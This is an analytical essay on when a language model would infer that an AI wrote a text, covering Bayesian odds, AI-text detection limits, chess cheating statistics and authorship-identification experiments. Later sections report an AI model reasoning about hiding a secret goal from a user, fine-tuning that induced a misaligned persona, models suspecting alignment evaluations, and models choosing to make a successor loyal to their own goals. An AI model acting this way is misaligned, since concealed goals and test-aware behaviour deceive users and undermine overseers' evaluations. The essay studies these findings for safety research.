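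Whether the handbook's ten chapters could plausibly be human work depends on how they appear. If they came out over six years with ten bylines and an editor's preface, a team would be the obvious source. If chapters containing the same knowledge came out in one voice three days after the commission, it would be very hard to believe that a team wrote them. A more ordinary form changes what a predictor should infer, but not who wrote the text. The compact proof's length alone would suggest a few people working for a few years, but Claude helped write that too.

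## When does an AI become the likelier author?

A text can be very improbable as human work without being evidence of an AI. Word for word, any ten-chapter handbook is almost impossibly improbable whoever wrote it, because its author could have chosen so many other words. An AI could have written it, but an AI could also have written countless other things instead. For an AI to become the likelier author, it has to explain the text better than human sources do, by enough to outweigh how unlikely an AI author was to begin with. Applied chapter by chapter, Bayes' rule gives:

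odds of an AI after n chapters = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here r₁ is the likelihood ratio for the first chapter, and each later ratio takes the chapters before it as given.

### The handbook's odds

Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% prior probability to a document of this kind having an AI author, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and each chapter is twice as probable from an AI as from a human. One chapter raises the odds to 2 to 99, a probability of 2%. Six chapters raise them to 64 to 99, or 39%, and the seventh makes an AI the more likely author. After all ten, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%.

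Both starting numbers are invented. Other choices give these probabilities of an AI author after ten chapters:

| Ratio per chapter | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.06% | 6% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 37% | 95% |
| 2 | 9% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 86% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The calculation uses the prior once but multiplies by the ratio ten times, so a small change in the ratio has a large effect in a long work. With a prior of 1 in 100, an AI becomes likelier than human sources after seven chapters if the ratio is 2, but only after 26 if it is 1.2.

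A constant ratio is too simple. The first chapter contains no evidence of breadth, so its ratio should be close to 1. If the doubling starts with the second chapter, the final probability is 84%.

The chapters also depend on each other, which slows the rise. Suppose again that one human source in a hundred is a thoroughly edited team, and that such a team would produce each chapter as readily as an AI would. From every other human source, each chapter is half as probable. The combined ratio after n chapters is then:

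1 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ)

The first chapter still roughly doubles the odds, but the tenth multiplies them by only 1.09. By then the predictor has nearly ruled out ordinary human sources, and the edited teams that remain would be expected to write another excellent chapter. The probability of an AI after ten chapters is 48% instead of 91%. Even a thousand chapters would barely push it past 50%, because rare human sources could produce the whole handbook, which limits the combined ratio to 100. Dates that leave no time for thorough editing would remove that limit.

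Measuring a ratio for a real text is difficult. Fowlie (2026), in *An attempt at a zero-shot AI discriminator*, tried to do so for answers to a homework question, using a freely available language model to stand in for both possible authors. The model calculated each answer's probability twice, once given only the question and once with an added instruction to answer like a capable high-school student. The ratio of the two seemed to separate clumsy human English from polished AI text. But seemingly harmless edits to the instruction changed the ratio enormously, sometimes because the probability of the first word had shifted, and Fowlie gave up on the method. The ratio depends on which human and which AI the predictor is modelling, so a figure like 2 per chapter is never a property of the text alone.

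### Other explanations for an improbable text

A predictor can consider more than two hypotheses. Each hypothesis's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the text if that hypothesis is true, and its final probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Any other hypothesis that explains the handbook well therefore lowers the probability that an AI wrote it.

Fiction is one such hypothesis. A novelist or satirist could easily invent a preface in which one person finishes ten expert chapters in three days, but they wouldn't need to get the surgery right and probably couldn't. Fiction can therefore take most of the probability that would otherwise go to an AI author when the context only describes the handbook, but very little once the context contains ten sound chapters.

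Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out jokes and fiction by adding more observations to the context, such as the document still being online on several different days, or detailed reviews from other sources. This can also make an AI author more likely. If fiction starts with a probability of 60%, a human expert source 30% and an AI 10%, observations that rule out fiction and fit the other two equally well raise the human source to 75% and the AI to 25%.

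A hoax gives a false account of how real chapters were written. A team might spend six years on the handbook and then claim to have written it in three days. In the earlier example, a tight schedule cut the handbook's probability under human authorship from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40,000. If one in ten such schedules were false, the probability would rise to about 1 in 8,000. The possibility of a hoax weakens the evidence from speed, but the team would still have to explain the handbook's breadth and single voice.

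Copying chapters from ten existing textbooks would explain the handbook's breadth, quality and speed of production. But the copied chapters would keep their original voices and terms, and would not refer to each other correctly. Compilation is therefore a strong alternative to AI authorship only if the handbook is uneven in these ways.

The text might also be a prompt that someone assembled to test a language model. Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor could come to rank this explanation above others for sufficiently unlikely observations, especially since its training data probably includes prompts. A prompt can contain almost anything, so this hypothesis may fit the handbook as well as an AI author does. If so, more chapters would not help distinguish the two. If both hypotheses started at 1 in 100, the probability of the AI-author hypothesis would fall from 91% to 48%. But someone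 or something still wrote the chapters in the prompt, and an AI is an obvious candidate. The test-prompt hypothesis mainly changes what the predictor writes next, since it might add to the prompt instead of writing an eleventh chapter.

### Prior odds that keep moving

AIs are writing more and writing better, which is changing both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio for writing, as happened with chess between 1990 and 2022. Researchers have measured the increase in volume.

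*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages archived between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text an AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 27.5% on the least connected websites and 11.6% on the most central ones.

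*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study of English pages, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also varied by type of site, from about 10% on .com addresses to about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about 50% of new English articles are mainly AI-written, a share that has been stable since early 2025.

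These studies measure different things. Graphite leaves out old pages, which make up much of the web. Visokay and colleagues include text that an AI only edited, and they correct for AI detectors' mistakes. Bestvater and colleagues report the share that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages, so language doesn't explain the gap between 10% and 24%.

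Using each share as the prior, and keeping the ratio of 2 per chapter, gives:

| Kind of text | AI share | Chapters until an AI is likelier | Probability after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| English .edu and .gov pages, 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | about 1% | 7 | 91% |
| English pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% | 4 | 99.1% |
| Pages in all languages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% | 2 | 99.7% |
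| New English articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | about 50% | 1 | 99.9% |

None of these is quite the right prior for a specialist handbook, which has little in common with an average web page. A predictor's prior also comes from its training data, which may be older than the measurements. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) also notes that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. For example, a person who has an AI polish a chapter is still the source of its aims.

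An early date can bring the prior probability of AI authorship close to zero, because hardly any text from before 2022 came from a language model. But the date given in a text may not be when it was written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models whether a human or an AI had written various documents. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a document was too old to be AI writing. When it used this argument on AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

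Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a much rarer author: a misaligned AI, far more capable than any human, that already exists without people knowing. If we again assume that the AI would make sure the text appeared, it becomes the likelier author once the probability that humans would produce the text falls below the prior probability that such an AI exists. With a prior of one in a million, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against the hidden AI if humans would produce the handbook one time in a thousand, but 10 to 1 in its favour if they would produce it one time in ten million.

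Adding details about the future to the request can't remove this baseline, because the AI might already exist in the present. But the threshold falls if the AI would be unlikely to produce this text, and it is hard to see why an AI would fake a handbook on soil chemistry and medieval music. Hubinger and colleagues also note that a predictor might explain an astonishing document by inferring some other difference in the world, such as a field being more advanced, which would make a human source more plausible.

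### Suspicious chess made of ordinary moves

Chess officials have a similar problem when a player may be getting moves from a computer. The move a strong program ranks first is often one that a good player would choose anyway, so a single move proves nothing. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes a method that adds up the evidence from many moves. Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist whose tests help FIDE, the international chess federation, investigate cheating.

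A player with a rating near 2100, which is a strong amateur level, should match the first choice of the program Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves in 100. The expected rate ranges only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, among the best in the world. The test expresses any excess as a z-score:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical size of chance variation. For n independent moves, each with probability p of matching, it is √(np(1 − p)), or 5 for 100 moves at 50%. A 2100-rated player who matches 60 moves in 100 is 2 standard deviations above the expected 50, a z-score of 2. An honest player would do at least this well about one time in 44. If the player matches 240 moves in 400, the rate is still 60%, but the expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so the z-score is 4. *Cheating Detection and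 Player Estimation*, a set of Regan's slides, gives the odds against this as about 32,000 to 1. Quadrupling the number of moves at the same match rate therefore doubles the z-score and, in this case, makes the result roughly 700 times rarer.

Rare results are expected when enough people play. FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players should reach a z-score of 4 by chance. Regan therefore uses this first test only for screening. A slower second test checks for a rival explanation, that the positions were easy, by calculating how likely a player of that rating was to find each move in them. Most often, the positions had unusually obvious best moves, and the z-score falls. Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as the minimum for supporting other evidence, and 5 as the level at which statistics alone might justify a verdict.

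The prior matters here too. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in face-to-face chess, compared with one or two in 100 online. Suppose a test catches every cheat and wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000. Among 10,000 face-to-face players, it will flag about ten honest players and one cheat. Among 10,000 online players, of whom 100 cheat, it will flag about ten honest players and 100 cheats. If the test instead flags players at a z-score of 4, which honest players reach about 30 times less often, the odds that a flagged player cheated are about 300 to 1 online but only about 3 to 1 face to face.

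These odds assume that every cheat would score that high, but the z-score describes only how honest players behave. If only one cheat in ten reached a z-score of 4, the odds would be ten times lower. Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Week 8*, raise the same issue for AI writing. One can look for departures from how people write, or for agreement with how a particular AI writes. Looking for departures requires no access to the AI, but it measures only how improbable the text is as human work.

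### How much text it takes

AI detectors try to distinguish AI text from human text, much as Regan tries to distinguish a computer's chess moves from a human's. In theory, their success depends on total variation, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

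Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation between AI and human text. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, which would make reliable detection harder.

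The limit applies to one sample at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that for n independent samples from the same source, total variation approaches 1 exponentially:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᶜ for large n

Here C is a positive constant that is larger when the sources are easier to tell apart. For example, suppose that some feature appears in 55% of an AI's sentences and 45% of a human's, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation for one sentence is 0.1, and it grows like this:

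| Independent sentences | Total variation | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The two results are compatible. If better imitation halves a small total variation distance between two sources, a detector needs about four times as many samples, but with enough samples it can always tell the sources apart unless they are identical. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

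Sentences in a real document are not independent, so each adds less evidence than the theory assumes. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived a minimum length that allows for this. In their simulated example, a detector needed 298 tokens (words or pieces of words) to catch 80% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones. By the same formula, it would have needed only about 160 if the tokens were independent. On real text, the best of the three detectors they tried caught 11% of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200, while wrongly flagging about 5% of human ones.

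Better detectors need less text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports detecting more than 88% of AI-written prose passages shorter than 100 words, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. How a detector combines its evidence also matters. *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) found that an older detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on text by GPT-3.5 but only 0.62 on text by GPT-5.4. The detector averaged its scores for all tokens, although the same score can favour an AI in one context and a human in another. Adjusting each score for its context before adding them up raised the AUROC on GPT-5.4 text to 0.85.

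The best current models can often tell from style alone whether an AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones, in a collection of documents averaging 751 words. Taken at face value, these rates give a flagged chapter a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.0001, or 9,700, which would turn prior odds of 1 to 99 for an AI author into about 98 to 1. The exact ratio is uncertain because the false alarm rate comes from a single mistake in 9,687 documents, but it is certainly far above 2.

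A chapter that the model does not flag has a ratio of about 0.03, which cancels five doublings. The handbook's breadth and consistency therefore matter most when its style favors neither a human nor an AI author. If the chapters read like human writing, those features have to outweigh both the stylistic evidence and the prior.

A whole can distinguish two sources even when single chapters can't. Suppose AIs and human teams both use the same ten voices equally often, so that one chapter in any of these voices has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose also that an AI keeps one voice throughout, while each member of a loosely edited team writes one chapter in a voice drawn at random from the ten. Two chapters in the same voice are then ten times as probable from the AI, and ten chapters in the same voice are a billion times as probable. A single human author would keep one voice too, so this evidence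 favors the AI only over the team.

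## Do language models infer authors from the whole of a text?

Bayes' rule gives the odds that an ideal predictor should reach. A real language model would behave like this predictor only if it estimated who wrote the text in its context, combined clues from different parts of that text, and wrote differently as a result. There is evidence for each ability, but most experiments test only one. A model might identify an author when a user asks, yet not use that information when it continues a document. It might also identify an author from one giveaway phrase without using any other clues.

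### Naming the author of an unpublished text

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, several writers noticed that it could identify them from their writing. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper, a journalist with a large body of published work, describes giving it 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author, while models from OpenAI and Google named other people. Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay written 15 years earlier and, after about 500 words, a fantasy novel.

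Others got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Stevens, a very minor internet presence, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move were enough to identify the author. But Stevens's prompt told the model that it had identified the same person many times before, which may have steered it toward people who run such experiments. One of Piper's readers similarly objected that if Piper is known for asking AIs to guess authors, Piper is a good guess whenever anyone asks.

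These were informal trials by writers who chose their own passages. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi repeated each prompt and counted the answers. One prompt contained two short messages, translated from Finnish, from someone testing whether language models could identify people. In 30 runs, Opus 4.7 named Olli Järviniemi 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer, 17 times. Järviniemi thinks Sotala is the more prominent of the two, so the model may have been balancing a higher prior for Sotala against evidence for Järviniemi. For a single bland sentence about a conversation with the writer's mother, the most common guess seemed to be the popular blogger Scott Alexander.

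Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews' authorship had never been public. Given one review, with no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time. A random guess among the reviewers would have been right 0.03% of the time. Opus 5.5 scored 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a freely available Chinese model, scored 5%.

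The models did this by recognising people who were already familiar to them. The researchers separately asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It had correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0, but 76% of those by people it rated 3. Piper found the same limit with friends who publish little under their own names. Opus 4.7 could not identify them, although it sometimes named other people in their social circle.

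A model may also be able to infer more about an author than its answers show. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, much more often refused to guess, and never identified the post's author when it did guess. Readers disagreed about whether the model had lost the ability or Anthropic had made it reluctant. Results can also depend on how people access a model. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used a plain programming interface.

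Recognising a style is also different from identifying the source of a text. The same researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only a username and the name of a forum. They then asked it who had written the comments. Among the 166 users whom it claimed to know and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the imitated user in 74 cases (45%). Asking for a username discouraged it from answering that an AI had written the comment. Still, a predictor that made this mistake with the handbook could recognise the author's style but misjudge the author's aims.

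### Adding up weak clues

To find out which parts of a text mattered, Järviniemi took a 500-word essay whose author Opus 4.7 consistently recognised and shortened it from the end. Removing one sentence reduced the number of correct answers from six in 12 to none. The sentence was about being anxious that other people would dismiss something as not objective, which many writers might have said. The earlier sentences may have provided almost enough evidence to identify the author, and this one the rest. Only testing the sentence by itself could rule out that it was enough on its own.

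An Estonian reader of Järviniemi's post gave Opus 4.7 two messages suggesting that their author was an Estonian who worked on AI alignment, and it named the reader seven times out of ten. When the reader changed only the country, from Estonia to Finland, five of the ten guesses named the reader and five named Järviniemi. The country and the profession together leave few well-known candidates, though neither identifies anyone on its own.

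Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about 34 new research papers. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked who wrote the paper when they gave the full text, but asked for two people working on the problem when they gave less. A full paper may also cite its authors' earlier work, which can be a strong clue by itself. Given reviews from open journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who didn't.

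Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts. It identified the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words, although each group had only about 30 stories and the longer ones may have had better-known authors.

The researchers also had an AI reword texts to hide their authors' style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31% on research papers, but from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews. The model therefore seems to use both style and content, in proportions that depend on the kind of text. Narrowing the list of candidates also helped, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76% when it was given a public list of 3,672 of the conference's reviewers. It could not have scored more than 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

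Models combine clues better when they have to reason about them. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether a human or an AI had come up with the ideas in about 5,500 documents. It was right 85% of the time when simply asked, and 97% of the time when given definitions of the terms and told to list and weigh its evidence. For Reddit users Fable 5.2 knew well, it was right about 90% of the time, and extra reasoning made little difference. For users it knew only slightly, the highest reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 8% to 44%. A model may not reason this way when it is continuing a document, so tests that ask direct questions probably overstate how much of this inference happens during ordinary writing.

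The clearest case of harmless details together identifying one person comes from training. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (December 2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and also true of other people. After training, the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A few facts like these can be enough to identify someone. If ten independent facts were each true of one person in ten, all ten would be true of only one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

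In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

In both experiments, the model made the inference through training. The examples changed the model itself, so it never had to detect a pattern within a single context. Training is a form of conditioning, but these results don't show that a model would make the same kind of inference from a ten-chapter handbook in its prompt. The model had also already learned a great deal about Hitler and the nineteenth century, but there would be no biography to draw on for the source of an impossibly broad handbook.

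### Writing as the inferred author

The most direct evidence that an inferred author changes a model's output comes from an early, very small model. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. The networks were given the moves but not the rules or the players' ratings. The larger network had 50 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a modern language model has, and learned to make legal moves 99.8% of the time.

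Karvonen then looked for an estimate of the players' skill inside the network. Using the network's internal state partway through a game, a simple classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method was 69.3% accurate on an untrained network with random weights. Some information about skill is easy to extract from any record of the moves, but training made much more of it available.

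To test whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen altered it during play. One method was to average the network's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and take the difference. Adding this difference to the network's internal state should make it predict moves by stronger players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The altered and unaltered networks each played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with these win rates:

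| Starting position | Unaltered | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that begins with 20 random moves looks like the work of very weak players, and Karvonen suggests that the network therefore predicted more weak play. Raising the network's estimate of the players' skill made it win 2.6 times as often, so it was already capable of better moves. Lowering the estimate is less informative, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse.

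From the standard position, raising the estimate added less than three percentage points. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network, which left it little room to improve. A model can't gain abilities just by attributing a text to a stronger author. This supports Hubinger's view that a weak model would be bad at imitating a superintelligence.

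In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players at a given rating, to see what changes inside it when it imitates a weaker player. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

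Maia-2's internal state therefore still seemed to represent the threats that its moves failed to address. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a choice of move, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14% to 83%. The retraining used the correct moves, so the layer may have learned something new about these positions. But most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating and tested it at lower ones.

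Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so this experiment doesn't test whether it can infer skill. It does suggest that changing the supposed author can change how a model uses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. If documents work the same way, a predictor that changed its estimate of the handbook's author could write a different chapter with the same knowledge of heart surgery.

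For ordinary prose, the evidence is less direct. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania told Claude and ChatGPT what to argue in two articles and asked them to imitate his style. Readers then tried to pick the human version of each article from the three versions. For one article, 67% of 613 readers chose correctly. For the other, only 47% of 592 did, and 38% chose Claude's version. Opus 4.7 had also recognised Hanania from about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*. It could therefore identify a writer from a text and imitate that writer on request, but neither test shows whether it would adopt a recognised writer's voice or views without being asked.

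### Suspecting a test

Models also draw conclusions about the circumstances behind a text. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its aims (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

A staged test can have the same weakness as the handbook. Every email and file may be believable, but an unguarded password, a careless manager and a tempting secret are unlikely to turn up together by chance. The 96% figure does not measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real work, since a model that always raised the possibility of a test would score 100%. It also concerns inferences about the situation rather than the author, and a model can consider that it may be in a test without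 changing what it does.

### Reasons to doubt that this is inference

These results do not prove that language models weigh hypotheses about authors. Articles usually appear online next to their authors' names, so a model trained on them could learn to associate a style with a name, much as it associates a country with its capital, without representing a person with knowledge and goals. This would explain why the models do well with people whose writing was in their training data and fail with others. Hubinger and colleagues themselves allow that a language model might be a loose collection of heuristics.

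The reasons models give for their answers are weak evidence on this question. Piper found that the explanations were often nonsense. For example, Claude justified one correct answer by claiming that members of Piper's intellectual movement famously love a particular film. Desai and colleagues tested a common reason, which Opus 5.5 sometimes gave, that a text was too old to be AI writing. They changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed on the separate questions of who wrote the prose and who had the ideas, no more than when they ran the original prompt again. The dates it cited therefore seemed to have almost no effect on its answers. They did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed its verdict on who had the ideas for 30 of the documents.

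A model may not settle on any particular author either. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the same Reddit comments five times, it named the same person every time for only a third of the comments. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. The model may have had no real hypothesis and been picking plausible names. A predictor that spreads its probability over many candidates and draws a different one each time would also produce this pattern.

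Karvonen's experiment is harder for the sceptic to explain. The network had no names to associate with styles, and changing its internal estimate of player skill changed its moves in the expected direction. But skill affects nearly every move in chess, so training a network to predict moves strongly favours tracking skill. Whether one person could have written ten expert chapters has much less effect on the next word of a chapter about soil chemistry. Documents that no human source could have produced were also rare until recently, so models have had few chances to learn what follows from them.

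For safety, whether a model's output changes matters more than whether it reasons about authors. Heuristics that made a model write more like an AI as a document grew broader would cause the same problem as careful reasoning about the author. However, a model that reasons about what people can do might draw the right conclusion from a kind of document it had never encountered, whereas a model relying on heuristics learned from ordinary documents might not respond to it at all.

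### From a familiar author to an impossible one

The handbook requires the model to conclude that no human source is likely, which goes beyond recognising a known writer. The 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues includes a sample from GPT-3.5 that ended by naming "an AI writer". One sample can't show how often this happens or which feature of the prompt caused it, and the model may have picked up the phrase from articles about AI. The phrase came at the end, so the sample also can't show whether the idea of an AI author influenced the earlier text.

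Models have since become much better at recognising AI writing. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models to judge separately who had written a document's prose and who had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for Fable 5.2. But the clues the models cite concern how a text is written and argued. They tend to treat hedging as a sign of AI prose, and an openly stated moral as a sign of AI ideas. They take precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Ten chapters full of specialist detail might therefore make the handbook seem more human to them.

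When a model infers that an AI wrote a text, it tends to name an AI it already knows. In a test with texts by 34 models, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A predictor that attributed the handbook to an AI might likewise continue as a familiar assistant rather than as an unknown system with hidden aims. The comparison is loose, because asking for a name favours names the model has learned.

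None of these experiments varied a document's breadth while keeping its length and style the same. A direct test could start with chapters that a model judges to be human-written when it reads each one alone. The experimenters would combine them into handbooks of equal length, each in a single voice, some covering ten aspects of one field and others ten unrelated fields. If the argument is right, the model should assign a higher probability of an AI author to the handbooks on unrelated fields. The experimenters would also need to have the model write an eleventh chapter for each handbook, since its answer about the author might change without affecting what it writes. Adding ten different bylines and an editor's name should remove most of the difference, because a team of specialists would explain the breadth.

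## Does the inference matter for a model already trained to write as an AI?

Someone who wants a ten-chapter handbook today would probably ask an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Developers have trained these assistants to write as a named AI, and most users would expect such an AI to give expert answers in ten unrelated fields. Inferring from the handbook that an AI is writing it gives the model no new information, because it was already trained to write as one. On this view, the inference is a problem for base models but irrelevant to the products people use.

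The objection is right about the evidence. Suppose a base model gives a 99% probability to a human source, 0.9% to an AI with good aims and 0.1% to a misaligned AI, and that either kind of AI is a thousand times as likely as a human to produce the handbook. After ten chapters, the human source falls to 9%, the AI with good aims rises to 82% and the misaligned AI rises to 9%. An assistant's training rules out the human source before the first chapter. If that training changed nothing else, the AI with good aims would start at 90% and the misaligned AI at 10%, and the handbook wouldn't change those probabilities because both are equally likely to write it.

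With these invented numbers, the assistant ends up no safer than the base model, because its training has already had the same effect on it as the handbook has on the base model. Its safety depends on what else the training taught it about the AI it writes as, and which AI that is remains an open question.

A text can still be evidence about which AI wrote it if the named assistant could not have written it. A handbook beyond the abilities of every known AI would be evidence for an unknown, more capable one. Ten expert chapters would have been beyond every known AI in 2020, but they are much weaker evidence now that assistants answer expert questions in most fields.

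### One character among many

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain how an assistant gets its character. During pre-training, a model learns to write as many different personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AIs. Post-training, which turns this base model into an assistant, refines one of these personas, called the Assistant. Each training example shifts the model towards the kinds of character who would give that answer to that question. This would explain why training on outdated bird names also changed a model's answers about other subjects.

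Statements about a character can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside models that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so post-training seems to build on characters the model could already write.

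Some of those characters are AIs from stories. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, reasoned about how to hide it, and gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model chose a typical secret goal for an AI character.

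The premise that there was a secret goal came from the prompt, so the example is not evidence that Claude has one. It does suggest that a few words of context can change which AI a model writes as, even after extensive training to write as Claude.

The Assistant draws on human characters too, so naming the character as an AI doesn't determine what it is like. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

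### Avoid AI characters or write better ones?

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues advised against training a model to act as an AI, because it would then predict what AIs do instead of what people do. Three years later, Marks and colleagues recommended adding stories and descriptions of admirable AIs to the training data.

Both recommendations assume that a model told to write as an AI will draw on what it has learned about how AIs behave. The 2023 advice is to avoid relying on those associations, and the 2026 advice is to change them. A human is also a poor template for some of what an assistant needs. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off and working with many copies of oneself, which no person has had to learn and few fictional characters demonstrate.

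*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions of AIs in the training data affect the resulting model. It compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

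The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers held out the rest, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

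| Training data | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
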